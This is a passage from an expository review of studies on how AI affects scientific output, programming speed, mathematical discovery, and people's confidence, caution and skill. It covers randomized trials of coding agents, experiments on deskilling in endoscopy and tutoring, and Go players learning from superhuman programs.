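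Singh and colleagues also describe a drawing system whose users, especially novices, cared more about giving their partner an interesting reply than about the final result. This focus may have kept them from giving up. A therapist or teacher could count that persistence as success in itself and care little about the quality of the drawing. A design studio that sells the drawings would still need someone to rate them.

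## Research and discovery with AI

Like a good story, a scientific discovery has to be new, but it also has to be true. Nobody can write an answer key for it beforehand, because anyone who knew the answer would already have made the discovery.

Important discoveries are also rare, so detecting a change in how often they happen takes a very large trial. Suppose 5% of research groups make one in a given year and AI raises that to 6%. An experiment would need about 8,000 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Results can take years, longer than most AI systems stay in use. Comparison groups are scarce too, because a team that repeats the work without AI usually already knows the answer.

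Researchers measure steps on the way to a discovery, such as time saved, projects started, papers finished and the quality of ideas. They can also check whether finished results hold up. The best comparisons cover the early steps, which are the furthest from discovery.

### Time saved

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial to measure whether AI saves programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

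The slowdown is now a historical result, because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters, because it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, since they can only guess how long a task would have taken without it.

Much of the evidence about AI in science consists of such impressions. For example, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would take less time, but METR's programmers had misjudged how AI affected the time their own tasks took.

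METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger.

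The main problem was that programmers had come to like AI too much to let random assignment decide when they could use it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, an average of 22% per task. If she keeps those two out of the experiment, the average saving drops to 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the experiment, but it can't show how much time AI would have saved on the ones she withheld.

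METR found other problems as well:

- It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI.
- Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them.
- Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.
- Some said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions.

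METR published its data, so others could test how much the missing tasks mattered. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* filled the gaps with assumptions that deliberately favoured AI and arrived at a 20% speedup, which its author doesn't offer as a best guess. The result shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on assumptions about the unmeasured work.

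The alternatives METR is considering also have drawbacks. If the experimenters set the tasks, programmers can't withhold any, but the tasks may not resemble their real work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the withholding of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules.

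Even an accurate measure of time would miss part of the effect. Some programmers told METR that they now take on different tasks, ones that suit AI, so hours saved on a fixed list may not reflect the value of what they produce. Working faster can also reduce understanding, as Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports from a trial with 52 developers.

### Projects started and papers finished

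*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026), by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers, tested Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The trial followed researchers for six months and counted what they produced. Anthropic supplied the Claude Code accounts and published the results.

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada, starting in March 2026. They set aside 248 who already used coding agents and randomly divided the other 960: 400 received two free months of a subscription that includes Claude Code, and 560 were the control group. The researchers surveyed everyone at the start, after three months and after six months, and about four in five in each group answered the last survey. They had registered their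 outcomes in advance.

After six months, the group with free access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. It had also submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, but the 95% interval ran from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so chance could easily explain that difference.

Access also changed how people did their research. The figures below are the shares of each group that used AI for three parts of the work:

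| Task | Free access | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

A robustness check repeats an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Running more of these checks should make results more dependable, as long as the researcher decides which alternatives to try. If an AI agent decides, it could leave out those that might undermine the conclusion. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts they studied mostly accepted their agent's preferences on such choices.

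Some of the control group also used AI, as the table shows. Regular use of coding agents among the surveyed social scientists rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. In the control group, 14% paid for the same subscription themselves, as did 31% of the group given free access after their free months ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering two months of free access. The effect of using an agent rather than not using one could be considerably larger.

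One explanation for the extra projects without extra papers is that coding is only part of the work. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean news report on the trial, names obtaining data and writing as the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job:

new time / old time = 1 − p + p/s

Here p is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If a paper takes 100 working days, 30 of them spent on coding, an agent that doubles the speed of coding reduces the total to 85 days. Even instantaneous coding would reduce it only to 70. An agent could make a larger difference to starting a project, which may require little more than a dataset and a first analysis.

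Another explanation is that six months was too short. A project that began in April may not be ready to submit by October, however quickly the coding went. The extra projects might become papers in 2027, or researchers might abandon them because they were easy to start and not very promising. A longer follow-up could show which happens.

The number of papers may also have risen without the trial detecting it. The interval for papers reaches 14.5%, slightly more than the increase in projects, so the data are compatible with papers having risen just as much. "No more papers" means that the trial didn't detect an increase, which is weak evidence that there was none.

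The project count also has a weakness because researchers reported their own output, and people would disagree more about when an idea becomes a project than about what counts as a submitted paper. A researcher with an agent might run a quick analysis of an idea they would otherwise have left in a notebook, and report it as a new project.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade papers for quality on six dimensions, and the two groups scored about the same. An AI judge might favour work produced with AI. Such a bias would have raised the scores of the group with free access, so it could have hidden a decline in quality, but it can't explain why that group scored no higher.

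### Why voluntary adopters look better

The 248 researchers who already used coding agents seem to tell a more impressive story:

| Outcome | Free access, compared with control group | Voluntary adopters, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers | +3.5%, not clearly different from zero | +27% |
| Quality score | about the same | +0.28 standard deviations |

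Only the middle column comes from random assignment. People who chose to adopt agents may have already been more productive, had more research money or worked on problems that suited the tools. They also differed in discipline and gender. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*, adoption was highest among economists, at 39%, and researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use agents as those with typically female names. This gap remained within disciplines and career levels. If economists write more papers than sociologists for reasons unrelated to AI, simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would overstate the agents' effect.

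But selection may not explain the whole gap between the two columns. Adopters had used agents for longer, so they may have learned to use them better and had more time to finish papers. They may also have adopted agents because they had more to gain. The trial can't test this, because it excluded everyone who already used an agent. METR's study lost many of the keenest AI users because they refused to work without AI, and the Anthropic trial excluded them by design. Neither gives a good estimate for the people who rely on these tools most.

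The trial also had no AI-alone condition, so it can establish only augmentation. An agent working alone might have produced worse papers, more papers, or both.

### The quality of ideas

Research can be fast and well written but still address a poor question. There is less evidence on whether AI improves research questions than on how it affects output, and much of the evidence on questions describes how scientists use AI rather than how it affects their results.

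Liao and colleagues analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring a new direction, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. On average, they followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to explain, check or revise its output, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise.

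These records show who suggested what, but not which ideas the same scientists would have had alone. The same limit applies to Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions. Its scenarios for faster discovery are projected from usage, not based on counts of discoveries.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pressing Claude to work on problems he chose and let it look for problems that suited it. This led to a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for those calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. These connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. They became more interesting after specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

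This fits King's view that people are still better at recognising which questions are important and not merely tractable. However, the evidence is one participant's account on the AI developer's own website. Nobody recorded what the specialists would have found without Claude, or what Claude would have found with better instructions.

In a controlled study, experts would rate ideas from all three conditions without knowing which condition each idea came from. Such ratings are noisy, as shown by the scientists who changed their minds about an unchanged idea, and they are only predictions. King describes how Don Swanson in 1986 linked separate bodies of research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome. A panel could have judged whether his hypothesis was original and plausible, but finding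 out whether it was right required a study of patients.

### Whether results hold up

Published results are easier to check, at least in part. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations behind articles in five economics journals, using the original researchers' published data and code. Across 4,452 of these data and code packages, the model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. It also made a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles, without loss of accuracy, and extended the analysis in 923.

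A discrepancy can be as small as a misprinted digit, so the figure of 3,460 doesn't mean that more than three-quarters of the articles reached wrong conclusions. Rerunning the code can expose calculation mistakes, but a perfect match doesn't mean that a result is true, because false data can reproduce the published numbers exactly.

The best-known example of untrustworthy data is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers posted in November 2024, when he was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Decoder, the paper described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it. The news media covered the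 paper widely, and the prominent economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor championed it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science began questioning the work. MIT reviewed the paper and disowned it in May. *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs* quotes MIT as saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The three percentages therefore cannot be used as evidence, even as a rough guide.

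As described, the study had nearly everything the rest of this literature lacks, including a comparison group, a real workplace, and tracking of ideas all the way to products. The reported numbers also shrank at each stage, from materials to patents to products, as one would expect if some discoveries never reach the market. But even with this coherent pattern, readers still need to know where the data came from.

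Before relying on a striking field result, a reader should check whether anyone other than the author has confirmed that the organisation took part and supplied the data. Some outcomes can also be checked independently, such as patents, which are public, and new materials, whose novelty another laboratory can test. Someone who knows the subject should judge whether the claimed output is plausible, since in this case the decisive questions came from outside economics.

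The other studies in this section pass these checks to different degrees. METR's data are public, and an outsider has reanalysed them. The social-science trial has registered outcomes and a documented number of participants, but its counts are self-reported and the company that ran it sells the product. An outside team could check the reported papers against journals and public archives, which would be a stronger test than another survey. Because the company would have preferred both papers and projects to increase, its interest gives less reason to doubt the finding that papers did not increase than the finding that projects did.

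### A proof found by an AI model

Mathematics avoids most of these problems because a proof can be checked line by line and doesn't depend on anyone's data. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses in theoretical computer science with an algorithm that Claude discovered.

The first hypothesis concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. The hypotheses stated that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

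The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², so the result has little immediate practical use. It matters because researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a blog draft from about two years earlier, which says the main reason to believe the hypotheses was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed.

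The proof depends on converting one problem into another. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast enough method for finding certain triangles in a network would also speed up 3SUM and APSP. Finding these triangles amounts to multiplying two thin tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them matter. The possible methods compare as follows:

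| Method | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Calculate each needed entry separately | N² × √D |
| Calculate the whole product with a fast method | slightly more than N² |
| New algorithm | N² / D^0.063 |

The new algorithm starts from a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Researchers had built the conversions mainly to show that the triangle problem was hard. When it proved easier than they thought, the same conversions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems.

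### Who contributed what

The paper is unusually explicit about who did what. Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes the hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it, and derived further consequences. Claude's original proof gave only a randomised algorithm, rederived some known results and omitted many citations. The published version gives a deterministic algorithm, cites the earlier work and is much easier to follow. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

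The AI's proof was enough to settle whether the hypotheses are false, so the two researchers could not improve on that part. They made the result more general and easier for others to understand. An evaluator who scored only correctness would give them no credit and miss the joint contribution in the finished paper.

But the record can't show that the people and the AI did better together than either would have alone. The natural comparison for the finished paper is Claude's first proof, but nobody reports asking the same model to simplify and strengthen that proof by itself. We also don't know what people would have achieved without AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed, and they might or might not have eventually tried Coppersmith's method.

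Claude's contribution is also hard to separate from the human one, because Claude built on decades of human work. Vassilevska Williams had helped develop several of the conversions, and she and a student, Shyan Akmal, had pursued the same basic strategy years earlier. To test how much that strategy helped, she later gave two publicly available Claude models Akmal's unpublished notes from 2023, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and with one further prompt each found the algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

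This is about as close as the case comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that a human idea enabled those models to succeed. But she ran each model only once with the notes, and she already knew which old paper contained the crucial idea. The test also provides little evidence about the stronger internal model that produced the original proof. It does raise the possibility that the researchers could have reached the result themselves by working with a public model for an hour or two, using their own notes. Neither of them had been using language models for research.

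A single success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. To judge how good a model is at discovery, evaluators would need to know how many open problems it attempted, how long it worked on each and how many wrong proofs it produced. A company that reports only the problems its model solved will make the model look more reliable than it is, even if every published proof is correct.

The division of labour was different in a second proof from the same month. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) concerns the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. It refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with the number of values. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and a formal version exists in Lean. The website that hosts the paper labels its text as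 primarily AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people.

Both results are correct, but people understand the first much better. Other researchers can learn a technique from it and try it elsewhere, while much of the second is still unexplained. Labels like these could make future cases easier to compare, especially if researchers also recorded the prompts, the human hints and the failed attempts.

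## What AI use does to confidence, caution and skill

A score taken while people work with an AI system measures their joint performance, so it can miss changes in the people themselves. Suppose an assessor sorts 70 of 100 insurance claims correctly alone and 80 with an AI. Six months later, she still sorts 80 correctly with the AI, but without it she might sort 75 because she has learned from it, or 65 because she is out of practice.

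### Measuring the person separately

One way to look for such changes is to ask people how sure they are and compare their answers with how often they are right:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of right answers

Someone who is 80% confident on average but right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and so is less likely to check an answer or ask a colleague. Researchers can also measure caution by letting people say "I don't know" and counting how often they do, which isn't possible in an experiment that requires an answer to every question.

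To measure skill, researchers test people without the AI before and after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group, because people improve with practice and get rusty without it:

effect on skill = change in unaided score with AI use − change in unaided score without AI use

If the assessor goes from 70 to 72 while similar colleagues who never used the AI go from 70 to 73, she has improved, but probably by one claim less than she would have without it. Deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had, differs from learning a new skill more slowly.

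The timing of the test also matters, because a test given weeks later shows what people have kept. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes performing well during practice from learning something that lasts. Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, so a smooth session with an AI can be a sign that people will retain less. Fan cites data from a learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students' scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised retention tests.

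### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that an AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and gave some people, selected at random, access to it.

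In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. In that experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without access to the AI's answers and 3% with access.

In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Some earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

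| | Average confidence | Right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29.6 | 28% | about 2 |
| With AI | 75.9 | 10% | about 66 |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | about 5 |
| With AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% | about 57 |

People with the AI were roughly two and a half times as confident as people without it when no money was at stake, and about twice as confident when money was at stake. The differences in the last column are rough because the researchers didn't define the confidence scale as a probability, and people also rated their confidence on questions they had declined.

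The money made no clear difference to how often people declined. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten about it, so the fourth experiment reminded them at every question and dropped the confidence ratings:

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| With AI | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

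With no money at stake, people with the AI gave wrong answers 47 percentage points more often than people without it. They refused to answer 30 points less often and gave right answers 17 points less often, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without the AI.

With money at stake, people were a little more cautious. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and they declined to answer more often and answered correctly more often. But under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above one half, and people with the AI were right on 17% of the questions they answered. On these averages, they would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without the AI.

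In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many web search results. People declined to answer 1% of the questions with the AI and 35% without it. With money at stake, they declined 7% with the AI and 39% without it.

### What wrong advice can show

When Marcoccia and colleagues combined the groups with no money at stake, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time and people without it 27.5%. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these figures don't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. When they tried GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. With models like these, fewer refusals could mean more right answers.

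Because the AI usually didn't know the answers to the chosen questions, knowledge gained from it can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the change can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That is true in hindsight, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that the AI was unreliable on these questions. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust it about a uniform.

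The experiments therefore show that people's caution gave them little protection when an AI was confidently wrong. This fits the findings that the raters corrected fewer of an AI's errors when it assisted them, and that the analysts were just as confident when they had followed an agent on every choice. An experiment closer to ordinary use would mix questions the AI gets right with ones it gets wrong. If people still declined more often when the AI was wrong, their judgement would be working even if they declined less often overall. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test a usually reliable AI or record whether people checked its answers elsewhere.

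### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from endoscopists looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

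According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no random assignment to AI use and no comparison group, so the fall may instead reflect differences in patients between the two periods, the season, or something else unrelated to AI.

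A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used an AI, while they used it and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

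| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, their rate was still higher than at the start, mostly because of which doctors did the examinations rather than because of learning. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's figure would still have risen to about 35.8%. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34).

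For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no group that never used the AI, and doctors normally improve or decline over such a long period.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were using AI for some patients during the months when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after a hospital introduced AI. Even a temporary loss could harm patients if doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others.

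### Learning to program with an AI

Experienced doctors already have the skill that AI might erode. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the trial of 52 programmers mentioned earlier, studied people learning a new skill. All of them knew Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

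The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.01), which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% difference. It wasn't clearly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group had typically run into only one error during the exercises, compared with three for people without AI, so it had less practice at fixing them.

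Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
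| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the code averaged about 69%, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The group without AI scored roughly two-thirds, so the people who used AI for understanding seem to have learned about as much. But participants chose how to use the AI, and more capable or curious programmers may have chosen differently from the rest. The six groups had only two to seven people each, so the order of their scores means little.

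The quiz came straight after the exercises, so the trial doesn't show how much either group remembered a week later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which probably encouraged some to hand the work to the AI. A programmer who needed Trio for a job would have had more reason to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do more of the work unprompted to reduce learning further.

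In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without such checks, a test of unaided skill can end up measuring how well people work with AI.

### Tutoring trials

Trials of AI as a tutor have found both gains and losses once the AI is gone. Fan summarises several of them:

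| Trial | Learners | Help during practice | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | about 1,000 school students, in three groups | ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | same trial | GPT-4 set up to give hints | no detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people in several trials | AI assistance | about 0.42 standard deviations lower |
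| Barcaui | 120 people | unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The trial by Bastani and colleagues is especially informative because it randomly assigned two versions of the same model. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have looked successful. But in the mathematics exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about the same as those without AI, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm but produced no detectable gain.

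Contractor and Reyes found a real gain, most of which remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to produce text lost their advantage when they no longer had the assistant. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

### Learning from superhuman players

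People can learn from the best chess and Go programs, even though a human partner can add little to them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier. It taught only ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

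Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% before they saw the solutions to 47% afterwards. Because the second set of puzzles was new, they couldn't have succeeded by remembering solutions. Performance improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. But the sample was small, and there was no comparison group that took both tests without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters may have realised only that the puzzles called for strange-looking moves. The test also counted a move as right only if AlphaZero had chosen it, and the second test came too soon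 to show whether the ideas lasted.

Go provides a much larger record of unaided play. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best alternative. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo defeated a world champion in 2016 and other strong programs followed.

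Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, but several results suggest they did more:

- Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice.
- It rose in the middle of the game, after move 20, when almost every position is one that nobody in the data had reached before.
- It rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

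Players also tried new things earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made the sequence different from all earlier games, and this move began to come sooner than the previous trend implied. Before the programs, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the researchers' quality scale, and afterwards they were still worse, but only by about 0.09 points.

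A natural experiment strengthens the case that the programs caused the improvement, which a historical comparison alone can't prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

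Players' style changed less than the quality of their play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings shifted suddenly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. The next three moves followed a similar pattern. These results are compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because players can begin in familiar ways and depart from earlier games a few moves later. But they suggest that the programs sped up change in how games begin only temporarily.

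### What separates learning from loss

In most cases where people learned, they did the difficult part themselves and used the AI to improve on it. The grandmasters struggled with each puzzle before they saw the solution. Go professionals study with programs but compete without them. The programmers who did well on the quiz had asked the assistant to help them understand. Where people learned less, the AI had often written the code or solved the mathematics problem for them, so they missed that practice.

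This explanation fits the evidence well, but no trial has tested it directly because, as Fan points out, none randomised how much of the thinking people did. Researchers can randomly assign students a chatbot that gives hints, but they can't make them think about the hints. Stronger students may be more likely to ask for explanations and also do better in exams for other reasons.

Extra effort alone is not enough for learning. The programmers who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and scored lowest. Retyping the AI's code took longer than pasting it but led to no better quiz scores. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, students who got specific instructions from an AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflection prompts.

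In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with synergy only when people also saw the correct answers. According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the researchers think this feedback teaches people when they can rely on the AI. This skill is different from doing the task unaided, and the synergy scores can't show whether people also got better at working alone.

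Lack of feedback may partly explain why the Polish doctors' detection fell in endoscopy. A doctor who overlooks a growth may never learn of it, whereas a Go player usually sees the consequences of a bad move within the hour, and a program can show exactly where the game went wrong. Expertise seems to matter less than feedback, since both the Polish doctors and the Go professionals who improved were highly experienced.

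The arrangement that is best for learning can be worse for the case at hand. Answering before seeing the AI's answer gives people practice, but the clinicians who read heart traces in that order were less accurate than those who saw the AI's answer from the start. A hospital could avoid this conflict by having its doctors practise on past cases with known diagnoses. They could answer first and then see the AI's reasoning and the correct diagnosis, without their mistakes harming any patients.
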